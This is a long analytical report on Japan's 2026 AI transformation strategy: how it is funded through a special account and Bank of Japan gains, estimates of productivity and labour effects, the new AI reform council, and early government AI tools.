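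The officials put the systems that central and local government need for AX in a fourth group, "other", which has no priorities, although Takaichi had promised in July that AX would begin with the administration. This doesn't break her promise, because ministries can still pay for AI from their ordinary budgets, and the officials said they might add more priorities. But government offices that hoped to rebuild their work around AI could not yet count on the special treatment that chip and robot makers expected.

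At the meeting on 6 November, SoftBank, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Harmonic Drive Systems, which makes precision gears for robots, spoke for the physical AI industry. Takaichi summed up their main request as faster work on a domestic AI base. Kawasaki said it would invest about 140 billion yen in robots and physical AI by fiscal year 2030. That is a little over 1% of the 10.5 trillion yen the government expects for physical AI by fiscal year 2040, so reaching the forecast would take many more investors or much larger sums later.

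Takaichi met physical AI companies again on 12 November. They asked for support for Japanese robots from development to mass production, and for several years of help for the firms that buy them, 日本時事新聞 reported. She told Kiuchi to reflect their requests in the growth implementation plan. Help for buyers matters most for the order of 1 October, because a care home may struggle to justify a robot if the subsidy covers only the first year and staff need longer to fit it into their routine.

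### The special account and the Bank of Japan's gains

The government plans to pay for part of the strategy through a new investment framework, separate from ordinary spending. The framework is for projects that are too risky for companies to take on alone and hard to fund through a normal budget. Officials would favour projects with a clear route to profit or greater economic security, and those likely to attract private money or raise potential growth.

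On 1 October Takaichi announced a special account, a separate pot of money within the government's finances. It is part of the framework and covers projects in fields especially important to economic security. She wanted the state to commit to large, planned support over several years, so that companies could rely on it when deciding whether to invest. A chip factory takes years to build, and a company may hesitate to begin if it knows only the first year's subsidy. Takaichi asked ministers to prepare legislation so that the policy could start with the budget for fiscal year 2027.

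On 6 November, Takaichi named a source of money for the special account. For years the Bank of Japan bought exchange-traded funds, which hold shares in many companies and trade like a single share. They are now worth more than the bank paid for them, and it had just decided to sell them faster. Takaichi proposed putting the extra gains from the faster sales into the account. She called these gains the fruit of Japan's growth and said the state should reinvest them in further growth.

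The gains will arrive gradually, but companies need support sooner, so the government plans to sell "bridge bonds" and repay them from the gains. For example, if it promised a factory 100 billion yen a year for three years but the gains came in over ten years, the government could borrow to pay the factory on time and repay investors as the central bank sold its funds.

This method gives the bonds a known source of repayment, which ordinary deficit bonds lack. But the money isn't free, because the Bank of Japan passes most of its profit to the treasury and the state would probably have received much of this income later anyway. If the gains go into the special account, they can't also pay for pensions or reduce other borrowing. If share prices fell sharply before the bank had sold, the government would have to find some of the repayment elsewhere.

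### What is known of AI's share

Takaichi said on 10 July that public and private investment in vertical and physical AI would draw on the investment framework. She gave no figure for AI on 1 October or 6 November, and she left the choice of projects for the special account to the budget talks.

AI may get less from the special account than from the rest of the framework. The account is meant for fields with special importance to economic security, and officials placed vertical and physical AI in the two income groups. The groups overlap, so AI could still qualify. A model that finds weaknesses in a power grid's control system, for instance, would have a much stronger claim to the money than a tool that writes advertisements.

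In December 2025 Takaichi said the government would put more than 1 trillion yen into AI-related measures (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, 2025). Investment in vertical and physical AI is expected to total 33.6 trillion yen up to fiscal year 2040. Unless the state greatly increases its spending on AI, companies will have to provide most of that.

### The policy speech of 5 October

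Four days after the order, Takaichi opened a new session of parliament with a policy speech. She said governments were competing through large, long-term industrial policies and fighting over advanced technology, skilled people and investment. She warned that if Japan alone stood still, companies and jobs would move abroad and the country could slide back into stagnation.

Sim (2026), in *'Those with determination will succeed'*, an analysis for The Straits Times, connected this warning with AI. He listed AI and chips among the industries in which Japan faces fierce competition from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and read the speech as expressing a fear that Japan's neighbours were overtaking it. He cited the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index, in which Japan fell from fourth in 2007 to 12th in 2026, behind South Korea and China. According to the article's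 summary, Takaichi is also relying on technology more than immigration to deal with the shrinking workforce. That would make adopting AI more urgent, since with fewer workers coming from abroad, more work would fall to machines or to people already in Japan.

The government has also linked AI to the value of the yen. *Food-Tax Cut Faces Fiscal Test In Diet* (News On Japan, 7 October 2026) reports that Takaichi sees making the economy more competitive as the best way to strengthen confidence in the currency, and that her government counts investment in AI and chips towards that. Her argument will take years to test because chip factories and robotics centres have to be built first, whereas currency traders react within minutes.

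### Who will pay

Doubts about the cost began well before the order. In February, private-sector members of the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy supported Takaichi's change of policy but urged her to keep the trust of financial markets, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Urged to Ensure Market Credibility* (2026). When the government published the investment figures in June, The Star noted that Takaichi had not answered key questions about how to pay for the investment. The July strategy relaxed long-standing limits on public spending, according to *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026).

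News On Japan reported that yields on 30-year government bonds had reached record levels by October, and that investors were worried about inflation, future borrowing and smaller bond purchases by the Bank of Japan. The central bank had raised its interest rate to 1.25% in September. Higher interest payments on its debt leave the state less money for other purposes, including AI.

AI also competes for money with Takaichi's other promises. She wants to cut the consumption tax on food from 8% to 1% for two years from April 2027, and to expand defence. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama has repeatedly said the government won't issue deficit bonds for the tax cut, but the government has not fully explained where the money will come from.

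Opposition leaders attacked this gap after the policy speech. China News Service, a Chinese state agency, collected their comments from Japanese media in *高市早苗施政演说遭多方批评* (2026). Takaichi had told people not to worry about funding. Mitsunari Okamoto, the leader of the Komeito party, said this worried him more, because she had given no grounds for her reassurance. Shunichi Mizuoka of the Constitutional Democratic Party accused her of expecting the public to obey in silence. They were speaking mainly about the tax cut and did not single out AI. Still, if the tax cut leaves a budget shortfall, the government will find it harder to keep its promises to companies.

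Others worried more about how the government would spend the money. In a paper on the July drafts, the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (DLRI, 2026) called for strict targets, regular monitoring and rules that make companies return subsidies when they fail to deliver. It also wanted the government to move money away from weak projects, and cited American, British and French policies as models. The November outline has targets and regular checks, but the detailed account in 日本時事新聞 does not mention a repayment rule. Without one, a company that built only half of a subsidised robot factory might lose future support but keep the money it had already received.

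Jiji Press reported that private-sector members of a government council asked for the investment framework to cover start-ups and small businesses as well as the 17 fields. Their request matters for the adoption of AI because small firms are the least likely to have an organised plan for using it, and few of them will build chips or robots.

Takaichi's main reply is that Japan can't repair its public finances without growth. In September, according to the prime minister's office, she said that a country that doesn't earn money can't pay for social security. She expects investment to raise incomes and profits, and so to raise tax revenue without higher tax rates. This could work if the investments pay off. But growth is both the purpose of the spending and the means of paying for it, so if the investments fail, the state will have the debt without the extra revenue.

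In the shorter term, Takaichi promised to control new borrowing. She also said in the policy speech that the government would respond flexibly if markets moved unexpectedly, as Takemoto (2026) reported for Reuters in *高市首相、「市場が想定と異なる動き示せば機動的に対応」*. On 26 October she told leaders of the governing parties that the budget for fiscal year 2027 would be the first to reflect her reforms from the start. She also promised to review spending and revenue, partly through a "Japanese DOGE", named after the American government's efficiency drive, according to the prime minister's office.

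## Would wider AI use speed up Japan's growth?

Takaichi expects growth to pay for much of her programme, and she has called AI indispensable to it. Most economists who have made estimates for Japan think AI will help growth. The government has used figures as far apart as 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year. They differ mainly because they cover different technologies and answer different questions.

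### Four ways AI could raise growth

Potential growth depends on labour, equipment and total factor productivity (TFP), which is how efficiently the economy turns labour and equipment into output. Masayuki Morikawa, an economist at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), put Japan's potential growth at 0.4% a year and its TFP growth at about 0.5% in *経済成長戦略と生産性* (2026). More women and older people took jobs, but average working hours fell so much that labour still held growth back.

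Labour productivity is the value added per hour of work, where value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from others. Japan's was 5,543 yen in fiscal year 2024, up only 0.2% after inflation, according to the Japan Productivity Center's *日本の労働生産性の動向 2025*.

The most obvious effect of AI is to cut the time a task takes. If a nurse saves half an hour by dictating her notes to an AI tool, her productivity rises, but the economy grows only if someone uses that half hour to produce more. If she goes home early, the hospital provides the same care and GDP stays the same.

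AI can also help with work that nobody is available to do. In fiscal year 2023, home care had 14 openings for every applicant, according to Mizuho Bank's (2025) study of the care industry. The bank expects the number of people using care services to grow from 7.17 million in 2023 to 9.32 million in 2040. If the number of care workers stays the same, each will have to look after 30% more people. Any time that AI saves care workers quickly becomes extra output, because clients are already waiting.

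AI could also speed up growth through investment. The Cabinet Office cites a forecast that yearly spending on data centres will rise from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Building the centres adds to GDP at once, but buying imported chips for them does not. The Cabinet Office (2026) found in a July paper that Japan gains little directly from the world's demand for AI chips, because its chipmakers have no strong position in the most advanced ones. It gains more from selling chip-making equipment and older types of chip.

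AI may also lead to new products, though this seems harder than using it to save time. Kim and Motohashi (2025) found that a firm's own data matters most for making its operations more efficient, while new products also require outside data. Firms also need data scientists to turn their own data into new products, and a small machine-parts maker is unlikely to employ one.

### The 1.3% and the 12 million workers

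In its July slides, the Cabinet Office estimated that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI would together raise labour productivity by an average of 1.3% a year and cut working time by 17.2%, the equivalent of about 12 million workers. Officials took the 17.2% from a January 2025 report by Mizuho Research & Technologies, *ＡＩ利活用がもたらす日本経済への影響*. They cited no study for the 1.3% and gave no period for either figure.

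The conversion of 17.2% into a number of workers is about right. The Japan Productivity Center's figures in *第2回 生産性白書* (2026) imply a labour force of about 69 million in 2022. Excluding the unemployed, roughly 67 million people were in work, and 17.2% of them is 11.6 million.

But this is a total of saved hours, not the number of people freed for other work. A cut of 17.2% is about 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. An office with six clerks could save one position that way, but a village clinic with one nurse still needs her there, so it can't use the time she saves to staff another clinic.

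Growth of 1.3% a year compounds to 6.7% over five years. Producing the same output in 17.2% less time raises output per hour by 20.8%. At 1.3% a year, a gain of that size would take between 14 and 15 years, so the two official figures are consistent if the officials had about 2040 in mind.

If the figures are based on every firm adopting the technology but only half do, the saving would fall to 8.6% of working time, equal to the hours of a little under 6 million workers. This treats the adopting firms as typical in size and in what they gain. Productivity would then rise by 0.65% a year, or 3.3% over five years. The Japan Productivity Center expects the labour force to shrink by 9 million between 2022 and 2040. Saving the hours of 12 million workers would more than cover that loss, but saving half as many would not.

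### What the forecasters assume

The government based its own growth forecast on a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated the effect of generative AI over ten years. Filippucci and colleagues took a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu had used for the United States and applied it industry by industry. At its core is a multiplication:

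productivity gain = gain per worker × share of tasks AI can help with × share of firms using AI

The estimate uses a gain of 30% per worker. AI could help with about half of all tasks in Japan. The share of firms using AI includes only those that have built it into their core work, so it is much lower than in most surveys. In Japan it was 1.9% in 2024, the lowest in the G7, compared with 86.4% in the communications ministry's survey.

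Tamura, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research added physical AI to this method in *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*. Robots would raise the share of tasks AI can help with from about 50% to 80%, mostly through farming, construction and manufacturing.

| Technology | Firms using AI in core work by 2034 | Extra growth in labour productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | About 25% | 0.5 points |
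| Generative AI | About 40% | 0.8 points |
| Generative and physical AI | About 25% | 0.9 points |
| Generative and physical AI | About 40% | 1.5 points |

The Cabinet Office's 1.3% falls between the two estimates that include robots. That figure is possible, but only if robots spread widely and Japanese firms reorganize their work around AI much faster than they have so far.

This method treats the gain as proportional to adoption, so adoption by half of firms would add about 1 point a year to growth from generative AI alone, more than in either generative AI scenario in the table. That level of adoption would be remarkable if "using AI" means AX, though it sounds disappointing if it means having a chatbot.

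By the same formula, a 30% gain on 80% of tasks would save about 18% of working time if every firm used AI. Under these assumptions, Japan would need almost universal adoption to save 17.2%, though Mizuho's economists may have made different ones.

For its growth strategy, the government used a much smaller number. In *成長戦略によるＴＦＰ上昇率の押上げ* (2026), officials estimated that faster AI adoption would add about 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, from a base of 0.6%. Tamura and colleagues explain that this is the difference between the OECD's middle and high scenarios, in which roughly 25% and 40% of firms use AI. The officials assumed that some of AI's benefits would come without new policy and counted only the benefits beyond those, so their estimate is a better figure for judging Takaichi's order than the 1.3% on the July slides.

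All these results depend heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula to the United States and reached very different results, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Acemoglu's estimate was less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Morikawa's *人工知能の生産性効果* (2025) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.1 to 1.2.

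### What workers and firms report

Morikawa based his estimates on surveys of Japanese workers rather than a list of tasks. In late 2024, 11.7% of those surveyed used AI at work, and he estimated that the whole economy was 0.5% more productive than it would have been without AI. In his next estimate, in *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026), more than 20% used AI and the productivity gain was over 1%.

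His study of the machinery industry, *人工知能・ロボット利用と生産性効果のダイナミクス* (2025), explains why the effect is still small. About a third of workers used AI, but only for 12% of their tasks, and it made those tasks about 20% more efficient. That is an efficiency gain of 2.4% per user, or roughly 0.8% across the industry. Workers who had used AI longer applied it to more tasks and gained more from it, so the effect should grow with practice.

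Morikawa expects wider use of AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over the next several years, and AI in research and development to add another 0.1. He calls the result a mechanical calculation with considerable uncertainty. It also depends on workers' own estimates of the time they save, which may leave out the time they spend checking AI's mistakes. Still, he reached about 0.2 points by a different method from the OECD's, which makes a gain of that size more plausible.

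A larger survey suggests that the benefits are uneven. In May and June 2024, a Japanese labour institute questioned 22,000 employees, chosen to match the workforce by occupation, sex, age, region and type of contract (Toda 2026, *日本における人工知能と労働政策について*). Managers and professionals were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than clerical staff to report that AI had greatly improved their performance, according to the OECD's *Reaping the benefits of AI for performance at work and job quality*.

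Training seems to matter even more. Among AI users, those who had both been trained by their employer and studied on their own were 37 percentage points more likely to report better performance than those who had done neither. Training may not explain the whole gap, because keen workers may be more likely to seek it out. Only 26.9% of AI users in Japanese finance had received training from their employer, compared with 60.5% in the United States. These figures come from the labour ministry's white paper of September 2026, which Noishi (2026) summarised in *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む*.

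Company records are a better test than workers' impressions. Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *AI技術開発とビジネス・ダイナミズム*, linked a government survey of firms to a patent database. Firms that developed AI had a temporary dip in productivity around the time they started, but were more productive in the medium to long run. The pattern was clearest among large firms and those that were already productive. The economists do not claim that AI caused it. They measured AI by patents, so their results apply to firms that develop AI, not to those that only use it, such as a builder who subscribes to a chatbot.

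### Where the saved time goes

Some Japanese companies have saved a lot of time with AI but gained little else. Saito (2026) reported in *経営「AIでラクして早く帰って」→社員「帰らない」* that the internet company DeNA cut the work in some tasks by up to 90%. Managers wanted staff to go home earlier, but staff stayed and said they had more work than before. Managers complained that AI had freed nobody for other jobs.

Kashiwamura (2026), in *IA y productividad en el sector financiero*, describes the same problem in finance, where staff now do more and denser work in the same hours. He calls this a trap, because people whose only reward for efficiency is more work may lose their motivation. The effect on growth depends on what the extra work is. A loan officer adds to output by seeing more customers, but probably not by writing twice as many internal reports.

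Civil servants seem to have gained some time, as *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) reported a fall in their hours. The time saved adds to growth only if they or their offices use it for something else.

Only 9% of the Japanese firms that the consulting group PwC surveyed said generative AI had exceeded their expectations, the lowest share in six countries, as the Daily Express reported in *Japan ranks lowest among six nations in survey on expectations of AI* (2026). This measures satisfaction more than output, and AI can more easily exceed a firm's expectations if they were low to begin with.

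The economist Kazuo Momma argued in *ＡＩは金利の低下要因か* (2026) that several things must happen before easier tasks lead to faster national growth. AI must first raise profits or wages, the gain must then show up in economic growth, and it must last for years. One obstacle is that the sellers of AI may keep much of the benefit. Mizuho Bank's *生産性の果実はどこで生まれるか* (2026) describes this risk for the United States, along with the losses firms and workers suffer while they adjust. The risk is greater for Japan because the fees Japanese firms pay American companies for AI models count as purchases from abroad and reduce the value added in Japan.

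Japan has been through something similar with computers. Between 1995 and 2004, its investment in information technology grew by 3.5% a year, against 16.4% in the United States. Its investment in workers' skills grew by only 0.2%, against 1.1% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain. Japan's economy grew by 1.0% a year in that period and the American economy by 3.4%. The collapse of Japan's asset bubble explains part of the difference, since companies saved money instead of investing it. But the labour ministry compared 30 countries and found that, for the same spending on technology, growth tended to be faster where firms invested more in people.

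Japan has not corrected this weakness. By 2021 its investment in workers' skills had fallen to 58% of the 1995 level, while company profits had more than tripled. A care company that buys an AI scheduling system but doesn't give its managers time to learn it could repeat the mistake.

### Losing a job in a country short of workers

Japan's labour shortage makes AI less threatening than it would be in a country with high unemployment. If AI took over some of a home care agency's work, the agency might fill its gaps without dismissing anyone. But AI is best at replacing office work, and the worst shortages are in other jobs.

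Hoshino (2026) of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute projected this mismatch to 2050 in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*. Without AI, Japan would be short of about 15.7 million workers. If AI software spread but robots did not, Japan would have 8.2 million too many workers in some occupations, mostly clerical, and 5.5 million too few in others, including care and construction. If robots spread too, it would have 13.4 million more workers than it needed. A forecast over 25 years is very uncertain, but the mismatch could start much sooner because offices already use AI software.

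Tamura and colleagues classed 22% of workers as easy for generative AI to replace, most of them clerical, and another 12% as easy for physical AI to replace, such as cleaners, packers and warehouse staff. They estimated that in their fastest scenario, wages in these two groups would fall by 0.4% to 0.6% a year for ten years, even though average wages would rise. The second group now earns 64% as much as workers outside the two groups, and this would fall to 54%.

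The same model predicts only small changes in unemployment. Over ten years, about 40,000 more people in the two groups would be out of work, but the number of unemployed people nationwide would fall by about 30,000. The economists assumed that nobody moves from one group to another. This probably overstates the wage losses, because some clerks would find other work.

Changing jobs is not easy, though. A bank clerk in Tokyo may not want to become a care worker in Akita, or be able to live on the pay. For cleaners, packers and others in their group, the problem is training. More than half of them are on non-regular contracts, and only 19.4% of non-regular workers receive training away from their daily work, compared with 44.5% of regular employees. Many are also unaware of the risk, because robots that could replace them are still rare.

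Some employers are trying to retrain people before their jobs disappear. Oh (2026) reported in *AI가 기업 인력운용도 바꿔* that Mizuho Financial Group plans to turn sales and clerical staff into AI developers, with several thousand of its 50,000 employees involved in ten years' time. Large banks can afford this, but a small firm with two bookkeepers probably has no AI work to offer them.

Young workers who already use AI seem to do well. In Japanese manufacturing, the share of AI users who report improvements in their work is 20.1 percentage points higher among younger people than among older ones, compared with an average gap of 6.7 points in seven other countries. The danger is greater for those not yet hired. New graduates often learn a job by preparing minutes, drafts and simple accounts, which AI now does cheaply, so firms may hire fewer of them or teach them less. Hoshino and the Daiwa economists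 sorted workers by occupation, not age, so their forecasts don't show whether this will happen. The shortage of young people gives Japanese employers a reason to keep hiring them, but it doesn't ensure that they learn the work.

### How much growth Japan can expect

The evidence supports a modest gain. An extra 0.2 percentage points a year would raise Japan's potential growth from about 0.4% to 0.6%. After five years the economy would be 1% larger than otherwise, or about 6.6 trillion yen a year based on its 2025 size. That would be a good return on a programme of advice and rule changes, but far too little to pay for the whole growth strategy.

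The gain could be larger. The OECD's 30% comes from studies of earlier AI tools, and agents that finish whole tasks may save much more. Robots could bring AI into the industries with the worst shortages. To benefit from either, firms would have to subscribe to better models and also reorganise their work and train their staff, which few in Japan have done.

Even a larger gain might not make the whole economy grow faster than it does now. The Japan Productivity Center expects the labour force to shrink by almost 0.8% a year until 2040, and an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth would offset only part of that. People in Japan could then become richer on average while total growth stayed low, though higher than it would be without AI.

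## October 2026: the new council and its picture of Japan in 2030

The council that was to carry out Takaichi's order did not yet exist when she gave it on 1 October. Kihara had announced it in July as a single body for AX, following an instruction Takaichi gave in June, according to the prime minister's office. The cabinet created the reform council on 20 October, 15 weeks after the announcement, and the council first met on 22 October. It drew up its interim report less than seven weeks later.

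### Thirteen seats for eight ministers

The new council replaced the one for digital administrative and fiscal reform, which had met 14 times since October 2023. The cabinet told the new council to transform society through AI and digital technology, on the premise that Japan keeps the risks of AI to a minimum. It assigned the council three subjects: rules and how officials apply them, AI and digital infrastructure, and the adoption of AI.

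The council has 13 seats for ministers, but 日本時事新聞 compared the list with the cabinet and found that eight people fill them. Furukawa holds three seats, as co-chair with Kihara and as a deputy chair in his posts of digital minister and minister for AI strategy. Akazawa and Nakatsuka are the other deputy chairs. The remaining members are Katayama, Kiuchi, the internal affairs minister Hisayuki Fujii, and Takashi Yamashita, who is in charge of reviewing the legal system.

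A group this small can agree quickly, and the finance minister takes part when it discusses money. But the health and transport ministers have no fixed seats, although they oversee medicine, care, construction and transport, where Takaichi most wanted AI to spread. Both attended the old council's last meeting, according to the minutes of the デジタル行財政改革会議 (2026). The chairs can invite other ministers, and the health minister attended on 22 October.

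The chairs also appointed ten outside experts: five academics, three business leaders, a mayor and a governor. Four of them had attended the old council's last meeting. None of the ten runs a hospital, a care home or a building firm. The council must publish its papers and minutes, but the chairs may withhold parts of the minutes.

### What Kihara asked of each minister

On 22 October Kihara set firm deadlines only for the three documents Takaichi had ordered. According to the text from the prime minister's office, he asked Furukawa for a description of administration, industry and daily life in 2030, due by the end of the year. He also asked Furukawa to review the AI law and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, but gave no date.

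Furukawa and Nakatsuka were to change rules "promptly" so that AI and people could each do what they do best. With Yamashita, they were to check again for "analogue" rules, such as requirements to inspect a site in person when a camera would do. Plans for self-driving vehicles and other public services would follow one by one. The government would not strengthen AI governance until after the New Year.

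The ministers were to plan for quick adoption first and leave much of the safety work until later, which fits poorly with the cabinet's premise about risk. The delay may not matter much for a program that drafts nurses' notes, because a nurse can read each draft before signing it. It matters more for an agent that orders medicine by itself.

### Three bodies for one subject

The reform council works alongside the AI Strategy Headquarters, which prepares the AI Basic Plan, and the Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the government on rules in every field, from medicine to universities. 日本時事新聞 reported that the government intends to sum up the reform council's work around June 2027 and use the result in the next AI Basic Plan, digital plan and regulatory reform plan.

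The overlap is clearest in licensed work, the tasks that only people such as lawyers or tax accountants may do. An expert panel under the reform council took up the subject on 24 November. Three days later the Regulatory Reform Council put it on its own agenda, together with self-driving taxis, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* (2026). The Regulatory Reform Council has five working groups and expects to report around May 2027.

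The arrangement has some advantages. Nakatsuka is responsible for regulatory reform and is also a deputy chair of the reform council, so he can stop the two from working against each other. Matsuo leads the headquarters' expert panel and sits on the reform council too. A report in May can also still shape a summary in June.

But in July Kihara had promised a single body, and a company that wants to sell an AI tool for tax returns now has to follow two councils as well as the ministry that makes the rules. Makiko Nakamuro of Keio University, a former member of the Regulatory Reform Council, told the reform council that while the ministry leading investment in physical AI was promoting it, other officials refused permission for trials. She wanted the government to name a lead authority whenever a subject falls under several ministries. Akiko Murakami, who heads the AI Safety Institute, also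 asked for a lead body with real powers.

Officials can change rules without a reform council. In August, two months before the council existed, the National Police Agency revised its criteria for allowing trials of walking robots on pavements. Only one agency controlled that permit. Where two ministries disagree, further discussion in councils won't help unless someone can decide between them. Because the work is spread over three bodies, that person may have to be Takaichi herself.

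### What the nine experts asked for

The first meeting lasted half an hour, and nine of the ten experts spoke. The tenth, Yumie Kubota, who leads AI robotics at the robot maker Yaskawa Electric, was absent. The Digital Agency published the minutes on 2 November, and 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026) summarised them. Furukawa had handed out a paper on the issues at the meeting, so the government already had plans for some of what the experts wanted.

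| Expert | Main requests | Government's plans or response |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories | Prepare for a surplus of workers | Survey of firms and workers on jobs, by March 2027 |
| Takahiro Sato, mayor of Yamagata | Money for municipalities; a cheap shared AI system | Consider extending GENAI to municipalities and sending specialists |
| Joji Shishido, University of Tokyo | A government team to assess AI and inform the public quickly | AI governance left until 2027; Shishido is in the group reviewing the AI law |
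| Makiko Nakamuro, Keio University | A lead authority on regulation; official notices that AI can read | Put laws and official data into machine-readable form; several bodies still share regulation |
| Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo | Eleven goals for 2030 | Support without an application is in the October draft |
| Emiko Maruyama, Keio University | Clear law on contracts made by AI agents | Expert panel began work on 24 November |
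| Tsugumasa Muraoka, governor of Yamaguchi | A system shared by state and local government; safety standards for agents | Safety rules for agents in GENAI; wider use under consideration |
| Akio Yamaguchi, IBM Japan | Sovereignty in every layer of AI | A proposed principle against relying too much on one country or company |
| Kyoko Yoshinaga, Keio University | Shared medical data; help for small firms; a review of laws field by field | Help for small firms to go with the action plan |

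Sato made the most practical request. Municipalities divide their work among three separate network environments with different levels of security, and he wanted the state to specify which personal or confidential data AI may handle in each. He also said that licences, cloud services and security cost municipalities a great deal, and that after a series of data leaks, residents vaguely fear that the costs and risks outweigh the benefits.

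Furukawa's paper acknowledged that some municipalities have only one person to run all their computer systems, according to 日本時事新聞, and raised the idea of a body to take over work they can't manage. Even with GENAI's free source code, such a town would need money for the cloud service and someone to help when the system fails, so free software meets only part of Sato's request.

Kitano questioned the policy's starting point. He expects AI to be better than 95% of people at 95% of their tasks before long, and thinks the government should design its institutions for that. He said most of the discussion was about labour shortages, but Japan might end up with too many workers. A survey of jobs would do little to address that problem, but it could show which occupations are losing work first, which the government would need to know before paying for retraining.

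### Four scenes from 2030

The old council's experts had warned against starting with the technology. Katsuya Uenoyama of the AI company PKSHA Technology wrote in July that Japan should first decide what kind of society it wanted AI to help create. The picture of AX was meant to describe that society. Cabinet Office officials showed a draft to the headquarters' expert panel on 26 October. The officials used one example from each of four areas, 日本時事新聞 reported.

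| Area and example | Today | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration: public support | Staff check papers and copy out information; people must apply for help | AI does routine work and finds people who need help; staff handle difficult cases and policy |
| Industry: manufacturing | Knowledge and data stay with skilled workers or inside one factory | Companies link their data; AI checks quality and plans production; robots do more of the work |
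| Daily life: medicine | Staff spend time writing records and referral letters | AI helps write them |
| Crisis management: disasters | Authorities wait for someone to report an emergency | AI detects trouble early, starts the first response and helps tailor information to residents |

The scene from the administration would change the most for ordinary people. A widow could receive a benefit she had never heard of. But officials could miss someone whose need doesn't appear in their records, such as a man who lost his job last week. If AI never selects him, he may not learn that he qualified, and he would have no decision to challenge, as he would if he had applied and been refused. A town would therefore have to keep accepting applications.

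The officials also proposed turning laws and benefit criteria into computer code, so that AI and other systems could apply them directly. Murakami told the panel to leave room for interpretation that protects people. For example, a woman who has fled a violent husband may still be registered at his address. Code that pays each household through its registered head would send her money to him, while a clerk who knew her situation could stop the payment.

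In medicine, the draft is much less ambitious. Some nurses already dictate their notes to AI, so the 2030 scene mainly describes wider use of existing tools. Furukawa's paper suggests much more could be possible. It includes a chart, based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, of the longest tasks AI can complete by itself with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length rose from about a second in 2019 to about three hours in 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. If that pace continued to 2030, AI could complete tasks that take an expert about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work.

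The trend may not last, and four failures in 20 attempts would be far too many for a hospital. But if the government believes its chart, it has reason to plan for AI that coordinates a patient's discharge with the care home, the pharmacy and the family, as well as AI that writes the referral letter.

The draft may be too optimistic about factories. Miku Hirano (平野未来) of the company Cinnamon AI told the Growth Strategy Council at an earlier meeting that physical AI would bring major results only from 2033. She expected most of the benefit until 2028 to come from generative AI, agents and vertical AI, especially in office work. If she is right, factories like the one in the draft will be found mostly at leading companies in 2030.

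Furukawa's paper also proposed an "AX blueprint" for each of eight fields, including care, construction, logistics and farming. These would be more useful to an employer than the four scenes. The owner of a small building firm, for example, could do more with a plan that covers site photographs, safety checks and permits than with a picture of a modern factory.

### Measuring the change

Hirano had also complained that the government used the term AX everywhere without a clear definition, so nobody could tell when Japan had achieved it. She suggested measuring it at three levels: how companies work, how industries earn money, and how the national economy is structured.

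She objected to the government's practice of counting people who had used AI at least once. She wanted it to count people who use AI at work three or more times a week, and also "power users", who use it at least ten times a day and feel that they work more efficiently. The first measure would be a clear improvement, but the second could soon mislead, because someone who gives an agent one instruction in the morning and receives a finished report in the afternoon would count as using AI only once.

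Furukawa's paper proposed measuring results such as the reduction in working hours. A group of six experts, including Matsuo, was to choose the indicators for the AI Basic Plan and decide how to track them by March 2027. Its questions included how to measure changes in how organisations work and whether to use public and private investment as an indicator. Investment is easy to count, but it measures spending rather than results, so a ministry could meet an investment target by buying an expensive system that its staff avoid.

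The group's deadline falls three months after the picture was due, so the government had to describe its goal before deciding how to measure progress. On 7 December it announced targets based on how many organisations use AI. It wants at least half of construction firms to do so by 2030 and half of hospitals by 2031, according to Awani's *Jepun tetapkan sasaran penggunaan AI bagi sektor hadapi kekurangan tenaga kerja*. Unless the government defines "use" strictly, a hospital where one department drafts letters with AI could count as much as one that has reorganised every ward around it.

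### GENAI and the answers to parliament

Takaichi had promised to begin AX with the administration, so the government's own tools are an early test of the council's picture of Japan in 2030. On 20 October, the day the cabinet created the reform council, the Digital Agency made AI agents available in GENAI and published safety rules for using them, 日本時事新聞 reported. Furukawa's paper proposed a large trial of such agents.

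On 30 October the agency introduced a trial version of an application that helps officials answer questions from members of parliament. It searches earlier answers and reference material, then drafts a reply, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. Officials still decide the final wording and the policy behind it, and the agency has ruled out leaving such judgements to AI.

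This is a sensible place to start because the work is repetitive and adds to officials' long hours, and an official reads every draft before a minister uses it. The main danger is that a tired official accepts a plausible draft that misstates an earlier promise. The agency could reduce that risk by having the application show the source passage for each statement, so that the official can check it in seconds.

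But the application is only a small step towards AX, because the procedure stays the same. If a member of parliament sends a question late in the evening, officials still have to stay at work to deal with it. To redesign the process, ministries and parliament might agree on earlier deadlines, or publish past answers in a form members could search before asking.

The government gives a figure of about 180,000 employees for both tools. It gave the same figure in July, before the agents and the new application arrived, so this is probably the number of people the programme covers and not a measure of how often they use it. The trial was less than a week old when News On Japan described it, too early for results. Civil servants with generative AI had already reported shorter hours, but testing this application would require comparing the time officials spend on each answer with and without it,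 and counting the mistakes they have to correct.

The test matters to towns as well as ministries, because the government wants both to use GENAI. A mayor like Sato would find it much easier to persuade worried residents with a measured saving than with the number of people with accounts.

### An "AI nation" after the United States and China

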